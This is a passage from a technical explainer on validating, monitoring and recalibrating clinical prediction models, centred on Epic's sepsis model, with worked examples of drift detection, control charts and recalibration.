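Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses boosted decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. A hospital can retrain the model on its own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed the model from the day it went live at four health systems that had each retrained it on their own records. They collected 227,091 encounters, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, and compared the sites using the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

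| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, one result per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 beat it at every site. Epic had therefore fixed much of what the earlier studies criticised. The differences between hospitals remained, even after each had trained its own copy. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35. The two sites where version 2 performed worse were university referral hospitals, with more sepsis and longer stays.

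The last row of the table affects how the other rows should be read. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless a complete blood count has come back, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and discarded those scores. This excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour, before the blood count. In Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest means the model detected about 42% of all cases. An early warning may have helped little for patients who arrived already septic, but a hospital that quotes the 60% to its staff will mislead them. The difference between the two figures depends partly on how fast the hospital's laboratory works.

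The researchers could measure accuracy only while clinicians were receiving the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are both part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, so the alerts themselves could have led to some of the model's correct predictions. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch from version 1, which suggests that this effect was small.

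### Three ways to score the same predictions

A model that issues a new score every 15 minutes produces dozens or hundreds of predictions per patient, and the analyst has to decide which count as correct. In a hypothetical case with an alert threshold of 25, a patient's score reaches 30 two hours after arrival, then falls and stays at or below 12. She develops sepsis at hour 34.

| Way of scoring | Result for this patient |
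|---|---|
| Highest score at any time before onset | A success, 32 hours early |
| Highest score in the 8 hours before onset | A miss |
| Every score, judged on the next 8 hours | A false alert at hour 2, then a miss for each score from hour 26 |

The headline figures from the four health systems and from Mass General Brigham use the first method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the other two on the same 31,951 hospitalizations at three Tufts hospitals near Boston, where version 2 ran silently without local training. With one result per hospitalization, the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. When the scores were judged hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when the researchers simulated a common hospital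 setting that mutes further alerts for eight hours after the first.

Their explanation starts with the time each analysis covered. For patients with sepsis, the first analysis used only the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alerts. For everyone else it used the whole stay, but those stays were short (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), which left less time for a false alert. The hourly analysis began two hours after admission, when many of the patients who are easy to rank had probably gone home, leaving the harder comparisons. Muting also lowered performance because early false alerts were common in patients who later developed sepsis. If the invented patient's score had instead climbed back above 25 at hour 5 and stayed there, and she had become septic at hour 11, the alert at hour 2 would count as false because it came nine hours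 before onset. It would also silence the system until hour 10, so the next warning would come one hour before onset instead of six.

Other teams have found smaller gaps. At Mass General Brigham the AUROC fell from 0.89 per encounter to 0.84 per score, and at the four health systems it fell by 0.03 to 0.07 when Wong, Currey and colleagues judged each score on the next four hours. Unlike Tufts, those hospitals had trained the model locally. Tufts also left out the first two hours and averaged the AUROC over the rest of the stay. The causes cannot be separated using the published figures, so the 0.62 should not be taken as the accuracy of version 2 everywhere.

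The time horizon also matters, and extending it can worsen one measure while improving another. In Michigan, extending the horizon from four hours to the rest of the stay lowered the AUROC per score from 0.75 to 0.72, because a patient who will develop sepsis next week may look well today. But the number of alerts that staff must check to find one true case dropped from 69 to 8, because sepsis had much longer to develop after each alert. The figure of 8 is relevant if the alert adds the patient to a watch list for the whole stay, while 69 is closer to the experience of a nurse who is interrupted to look for sepsis now.

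Researchers must also choose whether to count scores from after clinicians first act. Version 1 failed the test that excludes them, and version 2 does much better. At the four health systems, version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture. At Mass General Brigham, it did not fall for scores before cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores before the first lactate order. Doctors often order lactate when they already suspect sepsis, so some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis probably still comes from their suspicion.

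With the alert threshold set at a score of 9, the median warning at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before sepsis onset, but for a quarter of the detected patients it came less than an hour before. The alert caught 82% of cases, flagged 21% of all encounters and had a positive predictive value of 11%. The model had been trained on the Sepsis-3 definition. Under the other two definitions, its positive predictive value was only 6% to 7%, even where its AUROC was higher, because fewer patients met them.

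### Moving a model between emergency departments, and between intensive care units

Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model developed at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, is the best evidence that a sepsis model can work at other hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 in the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, even though the encounters took place during the pandemic. That spread of 0.054 is less than a third of the spread for Epic's version 1 at the nine networked hospitals.

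However, the move was favourable because Sepsis Watch went from one emergency department to others, and emergency departments are where ranking patients by risk is easiest. Its developers had warned in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that the Duke rollout did not show how well it would work elsewhere in a hospital. Most alerts would also be false. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity, was between 0.18 and 0.25 at Summa, about the same as the 0.24 for Mass General Brigham's copy of Epic's model.

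Pacmed Critical, a Dutch intensive-care model, performed worse when tested at a second hospital whose patients seemed similar. It estimates the risk that a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it, to help doctors decide when to discharge. The model carries the European safety mark for medical devices. Its developers trained it at a university hospital in Amsterdam, where its AUROC was 0.78. De Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested it at another Dutch university hospital, in Leiden, whose patients had similar ages and body weights and needed drugs to support blood pressure about as often. On Leiden patients from 2018 and 2019, the AUROC was 0.72.

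The hospitals used different record systems and recorded some inputs differently. Leiden staff entered the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, at a different rate, and the typical troponin value was different. De Hond and colleagues matched the two hospitals' inputs by hand, dropped those with poor data, added some on severity of illness and type of specialty, and retrained the model on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2015. The AUROC on the 2018–2019 patients rose to 0.79. Two more years of training data did not change it, so a few thousand local admissions were enough to reach that level. Because the team changed the inputs and the training data together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

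The retrained models' risk estimates were too extreme and, on average, too low until the researchers recalibrated them with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the event rate observed among patients with similar scores. The recalibrated model had a higher net benefit than the original model across almost all the thresholds that doctors might use for discharge.

### What to check before the first alert

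Many health systems switch on sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. The surest remedy is for the hospital to run the model silently on live patients, storing its scores but hiding them from clinicians. This tests the model on the data it would receive in use, including late blood counts and missing inputs, and keeps the alerts from influencing the outcomes used to evaluate them. Mass General Brigham did this for five and a half months and Tufts for eleven weeks. The four health systems that replaced version 1 could not silence both versions because their staff already relied on the alerts.

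How long a silent run must last depends on the number of cases. If the alert catches a share s of n patients with sepsis, the 95% margin of error on its sensitivity is roughly

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

If a model's sensitivity is 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points after 100 sepsis cases and 5 points after 400. An emergency department that sees 200 patients a day, 3% of them with sepsis, reaches 400 cases in a little over two months. A small intensive care unit may need a year or more, and it cannot use the emergency department's result in place of its own.

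Before looking at the scores, the hospital should decide how to define sepsis, how far ahead a warning has to come and whether to count alerts by patient or by score, so that no one can pick the most flattering combination afterwards. It can then use the silent run to set a local alert threshold and to measure how many alerts each unit would receive per shift, what share of them would come before a clinician has acted, and how many patients never get a usable score. If staff will read the output as a probability, the hospital should check calibration separately, because a score of 60 from version 2 of Epic's model does not mean a 60% risk.

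When the local results are poor, the Leiden sequence is reasonable to follow: check that each input means the same thing as it did at the original hospital, retrain on local patients if the ranking is weak, and recalibrate if the probabilities are off. Nobody has yet compared the standard and locally trained copies of Epic's version 2 on the same patients, so it is unknown how much the local training helps. Running a model silently also cannot show whether nurses will respond to its alerts or whether patients will live longer as a result, because nobody sees the alerts.

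## How can a hospital tell that a model is getting worse?

A silent run tests a model before anyone relies on it. Once the alerts are live, the hospital can monitor the input data, the model's scores and alerts, and what later happens to the patients. The signals available earliest are the least useful for judging whether the predictions are still right.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
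|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | Minutes to hours | Missing or late measurements, new codes, a different patient mix | A change in the risk of patients whose data look the same |
| Scores and alerts | As soon as the model runs | Surges in alerts, heavier workload, unusual scores | The same change in risk |
| Outcomes | Days to months | Loss of discrimination, calibration or positive predictive value | A sudden failure, until it has already affected patients |

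### What each signal can show

Checks on incoming data catch broken feeds early. When the Boston hospital changed its record system in 2008, a daily count of patients with a heart rate under the old item code would have exposed the problem almost at once. But no chart of the inputs can show that patients with the same measurements now have a different risk. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, extend this warning to charts of variable importance, which track how heavily the model relies on each input. If lactate becomes more important on such a chart, more patients have lactate values to which the model gives weight, even though lactate may have become a worse predictor of sepsis.

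Scores condense all the inputs into one number, so they ignore changes that make no difference to the model. But like the inputs, they can miss a change in patients' true risk. A locked model is a fixed formula, so if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, the distribution of the scores does too. Even when the scores change, the change can be small. In the halved-sepsis example, the number of alerts fell by only 12%, which a manager might put down to a quiet month, while the positive predictive value nearly halved. At the German community hospital, by contrast, the share of patients with sepsis alerts rose by almost half without a measurable loss of usefulness. Alert counts are therefore a poor measure of accuracy, though they measure workload well. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate medical AI, recommends tracking scores and inputs while outcomes are pending, then periodically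 checking the model on patients whose outcomes are known.

Only outcomes show directly whether the predictions are right, but they take time to collect. Identifying sepsis cases takes several days, because staff or software must apply a case definition to cultures, antibiotics and organ function. If a model predicts death within 30 days, the hospital must wait a month to judge each prediction. Feng and colleagues suggest also checking how well such a model predicts survival to five days. This surrogate doesn't have to be perfect, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. Outcomes also become a less reliable check once the alerts are live, because treatment prompted by an alert can prevent the predicted event.

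### A calibration curve that moves

Calibration usually worsens before discrimination does, so it is a sensible thing to track. In 2020 Davis and colleagues published a method for tracking it continuously, *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating*. An ordinary analysis fits the calibration intercept α and slope β once, on a batch of patients. In this method, every new outcome shifts the curve a little. Write p for a patient's predicted risk, c for the risk that the current curve assigns to that prediction, and y for the outcome (1 or 0). In the simplest form of the curve, each patient changes it as follows:

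α ← α − η × (c − y)

β ← β − η × (c − y) × logit(p)

Here η is a small step size, which a standard routine called Adam adjusts as the data come in. Suppose the curve starts at α = 0 and β = 1, the step size is 0.01, and a patient has a predicted risk of 10%. Then α falls by 0.001 if the event does not happen and rises by 0.009 if it does. With nine non-events for every event, the changes cancel and the curve stays where it is. If events become half as common, the decreases outweigh the increases and the curve moves down.

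Each patient's miscalibration is the gap between p and c. After the halving of sepsis, the curve would settle near α = −0.73, so a prediction of 10% would have a gap of about 5 percentage points. The method passes this stream of gaps to ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), a general-purpose drift detector. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values that grows with each patient, and compares the older part with the newer part at many possible dividing points. If their averages differ by more than a cut-off, it signals drift. Davis and colleagues made the test one-sided, so an alarm follows only when the recent gaps are larger. One common form of the cut-off is

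cut-off = √( (2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′) ) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ′)

σ² is the variance of the gaps. The sizes of the older part (n₀) and the newer part (n₁) determine m through 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. And δ′ is the tolerated false-alarm rate divided by the number of patients in the window, which makes the test stricter as the number of possible dividing points grows. Suppose that the gaps average 0.5 points in 3,000 older patients and 2.5 points in the newer ones, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the tolerated rate is 5%. When only 300 newer patients have arrived, the cut-off is about 3.5 points and nothing happens. By the time there are 1,000, it is about 1.4 points, and the alarm has gone off.

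ADWIN then drops the oldest patients until no two parts of the window differ by more than the cut-off, and recommends updating the model on the patients who remain. The length of this window therefore depends on the drift, unlike a rule such as "use the last six months". In simulations by Davis and colleagues, the recommended windows consisted mostly of patients who had arrived after the drift began. *Concept Drift Detector Examples*, part of the documentation for the drift-detection library Menelaus, describes another detector that first enters a milder warning state and then recommends all the data between the warning and the alarm. With either method, the window can be small. A thousand admissions with a 7% event rate contain 70 events, which is enough to correct the average prediction but few for re-estimating a whole model.

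In the longest test of the method, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained three models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and monitored them on 1.57 million more operations until 2023. The monitoring led to two recalibrations of the model for death within 30 days, four of the one for pneumonia and six of the one for unplanned readmission. All three models needed a correction in 2014, the first year after training, and the readmission model needed two in 2020. An annual schedule would have meant ten updates per model, at times unrelated to the drift. However, few hospitals have anything close to the 157,000 cases a year used in this test, and the researchers worked on past records, so they did not have to wait for outcomes.

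A fixed window of recent patients is simpler. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted 28-day survival in patients admitted with COVID-19 in New York City. The researchers checked calibration in the latest 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the model when miscalibration passed a threshold. The updated models always outperformed their original versions through several waves of the pandemic. However, the first check after a sudden change still includes at least 1,500 earlier patients, which makes the change harder to detect.

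### Control charts

Hospitals already use control charts to monitor infections and surgical results, and Feng and colleagues argue for using them on models. To separate ordinary variation from a real change, staff plot a statistic over time with limits around its normal range and investigate when it goes outside them. A Shewhart chart uses each point alone and is good at catching single extreme values. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) and EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) charts suit small lasting shifts because they accumulate evidence across patients, though in the EWMA older results gradually lose weight. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that forecast blood pressure, in which the link between its inputs and the outcome changed at the 30th patient. The CUSUM chart signalled at the 35th.

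A CUSUM chart for a risk model has to allow for each patient's predicted risk. The analyst chooses a particular failure to look for, say that the true odds of the event have dropped to half the predicted odds. Each outcome then adds an amount w to a running total that can never go below zero:

w = y × ln(0.5) − ln(1 − p + 0.5 × p)

For a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, w is +0.05 if the event does not happen and −0.64 if it does. While the predictions are right, one event lowers the total by more than nine non-events raise it (0.64 against 0.46), so the total keeps falling back to zero. If the true risk drops to about 5%, the total rises by about 0.015 per patient on average until it reaches the limit.

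A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a change. If all patients had a predicted risk of 10%, a limit of 4 would detect the change after roughly 200 patients, but a model that had not changed would trigger a false alarm every few thousand patients, or every two or three weeks in a department with 200 patients a day. With a limit of 8, detection would take nearly 500 patients, and false alarms would be more than 150,000 patients apart. The department would get its warning less than two days later and go two years or more between false alarms.

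### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. A hospital that tests each month's new patients separately therefore has a 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With weekly tests, the chance is 93%. If the hospital instead retests all its patients so far, successive tests share data and the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still reaches about 19% after ten tests. Testing many quantities also produces more false alarms. A hospital that tests 91 inputs at the 5% level will get four or five false alarms on average in each round of tests, even if no input has changed.

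The simplest way to correct for repeated testing is to divide the significance level by the number of planned tests. Sequential tests instead allow any number of checks. One version uses the same w as the CUSUM chart. The hospital starts with the number 1 and, after each patient, multiplies it by e^w, which is about 1.05 after a non-event and 0.53 after an event at a predicted risk of 10%. If the predictions are right, the expected value of the product stays at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore check the product after every patient and stop the test the first time it reaches 20.

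That guarantee makes the sequential test slow to react to a late change. After 10,000 patients with no change in risk, the product is so small that raising it to 20 would take about 12,000 patients with the changed risk. A CUSUM chart with a limit of 4 would need roughly 200. The hospital can restart the sequential test at intervals, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm. A CUSUM chart with a high limit is usually better for open-ended monitoring of a model that may work well for years before it fails.

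False alarms also do damage when each one triggers an update. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) reports that, on airline data, a model's accuracy was 48.6% when an over-sensitive detector raised 36 alarms, and 58.3% when the detector's threshold was adjusted and it raised three.

### Detecting a shift before the outcomes arrive

Some methods use the model's scores to estimate how common the event has become. In the example with 80% sensitivity and a 15% false-alarm rate, the share of patients who trigger an alert depends on the share who have sepsis:

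share with sepsis = (share with alerts − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15)

When 19.6% of patients trigger alerts, the formula gives a sepsis rate of 7%, and when 17.3% do, it gives 3.5%. Both estimates are correct, and neither requires diagnosing any patients. The method relies on the label shift assumption that patients with and without sepsis look the same as before. If influenza raises the false-alarm rate from 15% to 17% while the sepsis rate halves to 3.5%, alerts stay at about 19% and the formula gives a sepsis rate of about 6.5%.

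Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, built a detector on this idea. They used records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards, not in emergency or intensive care, at five academic and two community hospitals in Toronto from 2010 to August 2020. Their model was a neural network for sequences that used 91 inputs to estimate, every 24 hours, each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. The detector compares the model's outputs for a reference group of patients with its outputs for a new group, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

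MMD² = average similarity within the reference group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

The result is close to zero if the two groups come from the same distribution. Subasri and colleagues chose this combination after trying several detectors on artificial shifts, made by adding random noise to the data or swapping inputs. They then tried it on real changes.

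| Change | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, larger in younger groups |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Different numbers of two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for clots), at one hospital | Yes |
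| New high-sensitivity troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Patients' sex | No |
| COVID-19, pandemic period as a whole | No |
| COVID-19, 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The pandemic result shows how much the length of the window matters, since a disruption that lasts weeks can disappear in an average over months. The troponin result is harder to interpret, because either the new test had no effect on this model's predictions or the detector missed the effect.

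The shifts it found came with losses in accuracy, mainly in particular patient groups. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. For patients with diseases of the nervous system, it fell by 0.26 after the BNP change. The margins of 0.03 to 0.04 given with these figures come from training the network five times with different random starting weights, so they leave out the uncertainty from having few patients in a group.

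Subasri and colleagues simulated March 2019 to August 2020 day by day and updated the model when the detector found a shift, which worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, with 1,000 encounters in each test and a significance level of 0.01. Longer training made the network fit the latest patients too closely and lose what it had learned from earlier ones. Eighteen months allows only about four updates 120 days apart, so there is little evidence for these settings, and the researchers say other sites would need to find their own.

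They report that the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than the locked model's during the pandemic. An improvement is plausible, but one this large is hard to believe. Because no AUROC can exceed 1, the locked model's would have had to fall to 0.56 or lower, close to guessing, during a period in which the detector found no overall shift. The detector did not need outcomes, but the updates did, and the 60-day window was partly meant to allow for delays in recording deaths.

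Detectors based on inputs or scores miss some degradation. In the four live systems that Kopanitsa followed, changes in patients' age, sex and other characteristics had almost no association with the fall in the calibration slope. The fall did accompany late and missing data, so counting missing inputs would have been more useful there than testing whether the population had changed. If a new treatment halves the death rate of patients who look the same on admission, the inputs don't change, and even a perfect detector of input shifts will find nothing. There is also little evidence from live use of these detectors. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a study of retinal photographs, found that they worked in simulation, but recommends trying them on past shifts in a deployed system before using them in live surveillance.

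### How many patients does a check need?

Suppose a hospital wants to notice when a model's O/E ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.8, which means that a fifth of the predicted events no longer happen. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the drop. The observed number of events varies by chance by about the square root of the expected number, which gives

expected events ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (1 − 0.8)² = 196

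The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With about 200 expected events, the count typically varies by about 14 by chance, so a shortfall of 40 would be unusual. The number of admissions needed to expect 200 events depends on how common the event is.

| Event rate | Admissions needed | Time at 200 admissions a day | Time for a subgroup with a tenth of the admissions |
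|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2,800 | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 2% | about 10,000 | 7 weeks | 16 months |

These figures assume a single test. A hospital that plans twelve monthly tests and divides the 5% false-alarm rate among them needs about 340 expected events in each. Halving the drop in the O/E ratio quadruples the number of expected events needed, so detecting a ratio of 0.9 in a single test takes nearly 800. Checking the whole calibration curve takes more data than checking one ratio, because each part of the risk range needs enough patients. *Calibration* (2019) makes the same point about testing a model at a new hospital.

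A model's decline is harder to detect in a subgroup because there is less data. Davis and colleagues held back a fifth of the 2013 operations for testing, which included about 2,600 women, probably fewer than 30 of whom died. The O/E ratio for death was 0.34 lower in women than in men, which would matter if real, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.67 to +0.09. Overall calibration can also look good while a subgroup's gets worse, or recover while a subgroup's does not. When Davis and colleagues updated the surgical models to restore overall calibration, some gaps between groups closed and others widened.

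A small intensive care unit has this problem with all its patients. If it admits 600 people a year and 10% die, it expects 60 deaths, and reaching 200 takes more than three years. After one year, it has about a one in three chance of detecting a fall in the O/E ratio to 0.8, and it could reliably detect only a fall to about 0.64 or lower. The unit can pool its data with similar units that use the same model, but this can hide a failure that affects only one of them. Results from Epic's first sepsis model differed considerably even within one hospital network. Without pooling, the unit has to rely on checks that need few patients, such as missing inputs, alerts per shift and reports from staff, and accept that a moderate loss of calibration may go unnoticed for years.

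### Should formal monitoring be standard?

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that it should. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. Most checking, in their account, is manual, occasional and based on averages, so patients may come to harm before clinicians notice a decline. They want hospitals to monitor with statistical tests that have known error rates, first for a change in the data and then, if there is one, for a loss of performance. Where M₀ is performance before launch, M₁ performance now and τ the largest drop that the hospital is willing to tolerate, the performance test compares two hypotheses:

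H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  against  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

Testing against a tolerance τ is better than testing for any change at all, because the hospital has to decide beforehand how large a drop in performance matters.

But if the performance test runs only after the test on incoming data detects a change, a model that fails without a visible change in its inputs never gets a performance test. The proposal includes a joint test on inputs and outcomes that could catch such a failure, but it needs the outcomes that are in short supply. The performance test also assumes that the model is still good enough unless the data show otherwise. The small intensive care unit above has so few patients that its model would pass in most years even if a fifth of the predicted deaths had stopped happening. A safer rule for high-stakes models would keep a model in use without review only if the data show that any drop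 in performance is smaller than τ. Models in small units would then fail often, but staff would at least know that they lack the evidence. The tests also assume that patients within each period are independent of one another, which is doubtful during an influenza season or when the same patient contributes a score every 15 minutes.

The most common practical objection is the work needed to establish what happened to each patient. Feng and colleagues describe how much this can take. For example, to update a model that predicts delirium in intensive care, researchers needed assessors who agreed with each other and did not know the model's predictions. Dolin and colleagues accept that outcomes are scarce and propose reviewing the patients who would add the most information, which they list as an open problem. Common events that can be identified automatically, such as death in hospital, take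 little work to track, so a hospital has little excuse for not tracking the O/E ratio for them.

Billing codes and laboratory results cost less to collect than reviewed diagnoses and can stand in for them, but their meaning also changes over time. When US payment rules for sepsis changed, a monitor based on billing codes would have raised an alarm even if patients' illnesses had not changed, and updating the model in response would have trained it on the new billing habits. Reviewing a small random sample of charts each month protects against this by showing whether the codes still match the diagnoses.

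The last objection is that nobody will act on the alarms. An alarm doesn't identify its cause, so staff have to check the possibilities, from a faulty sensor to a new treatment guideline. Feng and colleagues recommend listing possible causes in advance on a cause-and-effect diagram and telling the team about planned changes in the hospital so that it can expect some shifts. They also want a permanent unit to do this work, although hospitals and vendors disagree about who is responsible. The most useful step is to plan the response in advance, as COMPOSER's team did. For each chart, a hospital can record what staff will check first and which results would lead them to leave the model alone, recalibrate it or switch it off.

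## How is a model recalibrated on new patients?

When monitoring or a silent run shows that a model's probabilities are wrong, the hospital can use recent patients with known outcomes to change anything from one number to every weight in the model. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 guidance papers, lists recalibration, revision and extension as the usual updates. Recalibration adjusts the model's output, revision re-estimates the effects of individual inputs, and extension adds new inputs. Larger changes can correct more kinds of error but need more patients.

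Recalibration needs only the model's old probabilities and the patients' outcomes. A hospital can therefore recalibrate a vendor's neural network without seeing inside it.

### Changing the intercept

The smallest correction adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds:

logit(new p) = α + logit(p)

This correction to the predictions uses the equation that defined the calibration intercept. To find α, an analyst fits a logistic regression to the new patients' outcomes, with the multiplier on logit(p) fixed at 1. After the correction, the average predicted risk equals the observed event rate in those patients.

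Suppose the model gives every patient in a group a risk of 20%, but only 10% have the event. The predicted odds are 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and the observed odds are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The correction multiplies everyone's odds by (1/9) / (1/4) = 4/9, so α = ln(4/9) ≈ −0.81.

| Old prediction | Old odds | New odds | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | 4/81 | 5% |
| 20% | 1/4 | 1/9 | 10% |
| 25% | 1/3 | 4/27 | 13% |
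| 43% | 3/4 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 | 4/9 | 31% |
| 80% | 4 | 16/9 | 64% |

If the alert threshold is 25%, patients whose old score was between 25% and 43% no longer trigger an alert. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. If a vendor does not allow changes to the probabilities, the hospital can get the same alerts by raising the threshold from 25% to 43%, though clinicians will still see the uncorrected probabilities.

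The factor 4/9 is exact only because every patient in the group had the same prediction. If half had a prediction of 5% and half 35%, the average would still be 20%, but the factor that brings it down to 10% would be about 0.41. The regression finds the right factor for any mix of predictions.

An intercept correction fixes pure label shift. In the halved-sepsis example, adding −0.73 to every patient's log-odds would make all the probabilities correct again. But a change in the event rate does not by itself mean the intercept is wrong. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, applied a model that predicts death within six months of a traumatic brain injury to 822 patients from a European survey. In the trials used to develop the model, 24% of patients had died, compared with 34% in the survey. Yet the calibration intercept was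 −0.01, close to the ideal of 0, because the survey patients' recorded characteristics already accounted for the additional deaths.

### Changing the slope, or fitting a curve

The brain-injury model did have another fault. Its calibration slope was 1.25, so its predictions were not extreme enough. Adding a constant cannot repair that. Logistic recalibration also multiplies the log-odds by a slope:

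logit(new p) = α + β × logit(p)

If a model's predictions are too extreme, recalibration might give α = −0.5 and β = 0.7. A prediction of 90% then becomes 74%, 50% becomes 38%, and 5% becomes 7%. Predictions above about 16% go down and those below go up. Patients stay in the same order of predicted risk as long as β is positive.

If a model is right for low-risk and high-risk patients but wrong for those in between, a straight line on the log-odds scale cannot correct it, but the analyst can fit a curve instead. Isotonic regression, which the Leiden researchers used on their intensive-care model, assumes only that the true risk never falls as the score rises. Suppose five groups of patients, in order of score, have event rates of 4%, 9%, 7%, 15% and 30%. The drop from 9% to 7% breaks this rule, so the method merges those two groups and, if they are the same size, gives both 8%. Patients in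 the merged group now have identical predictions, so some of the ranking is lost. A spline avoids these flat steps by joining several short curves smoothly, but it can fit chance variation if there are few events.

The number of events needed for recalibration depends on what is being estimated. With 100 events at a rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error on α is about ±0.2, which puts the odds multiplier within about a fifth of its true value. The margin on β is also about ±0.2 if the predictions are moderately spread out, so the true slope could easily be 1 when the measured slope is 0.85. With 400 events, both margins shrink to about ±0.1. Fitting a curve takes more events, as checking one does, because each part of the curve depends mainly on the patients with scores in that range. If only 20 patients have the highest scores and 30% of them have the event, the margin on that rate is about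 ±20 percentage points.

All these methods give the same new score to any two patients who had the same old score, even if the model scores one kind of patient too high and another too low.

### Re-estimating the coefficients

Revision can separate those patients because it changes the weight of individual inputs. For a logistic regression with inputs x₁ to xₖ, the analyst keeps the inputs and estimates every coefficient again on the new patients:

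logit(new p) = α + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

A neural network or a set of decision trees has no such short list of coefficients. Feng, in *Updating risk prediction models*, a lecture at the University of California, San Francisco, gives a version that works for any model. It keeps the old score and adds a correction for selected inputs:

logit(new p) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(p) + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

If the effect of age has changed, for example, the analyst adds only age. When nobody knows which effects have changed, the analyst can include all the inputs and penalize large values of γ, which shrinks unnecessary corrections towards zero. Retraining a complex model takes far more data.

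Revising a model's coefficients risks overfitting them to chance features of the new sample. Vergouwe and colleagues give an example from prostate cancer. Their model estimated the probability that a tumour was indolent, meaning slow-growing and unlikely to cause harm. It was developed on clinical patients, 20% of whom had indolent tumours, and badly underestimated the probability in 278 men from a screening programme, where the figure was 49%. The calibration intercept was 2.58, but the slope was 1.01, so changing the intercept alone was enough. When the researchers re-estimated all seven coefficients anyway, the weight of one biopsy grade went from −0.05 to −1.74. After correction for overfitting, the revised model's calibration slope was 0.86, worse than with the intercept change alone. When they used only the first 100 men, it was 0.76.

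That sample had 136 events, or about 19 per coefficient. The brain-injury data had about 35 events per coefficient, and the slope after revision was 0.96. The last column of this table gives rough guides based on these examples and the margins above.

| Correction | What it can repair | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Odds that are too high or too low by the same factor for everyone | About 100 |
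| Intercept and slope | Also predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough | 100 to 400 |
| Isotonic regression or spline | Also errors that vary along the risk range | Several hundred, with enough in each part of the range |
| All coefficients | Also inputs whose effect on risk has changed | 20 to 35 or more per coefficient |

### Choosing the smallest sufficient correction

An analyst who tries every correction and keeps the one that fits best will nearly always choose revision, because a formula with more adjustable numbers fits the same patients at least as well. Vergouwe and colleagues propose a closed testing procedure, a fixed sequence of tests that keeps the overall risk of a needless update near 5%. Each test compares the fully revised model with a simpler version, using the statistic

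2 × (log-likelihood of the revised model − log-likelihood of the simpler model)

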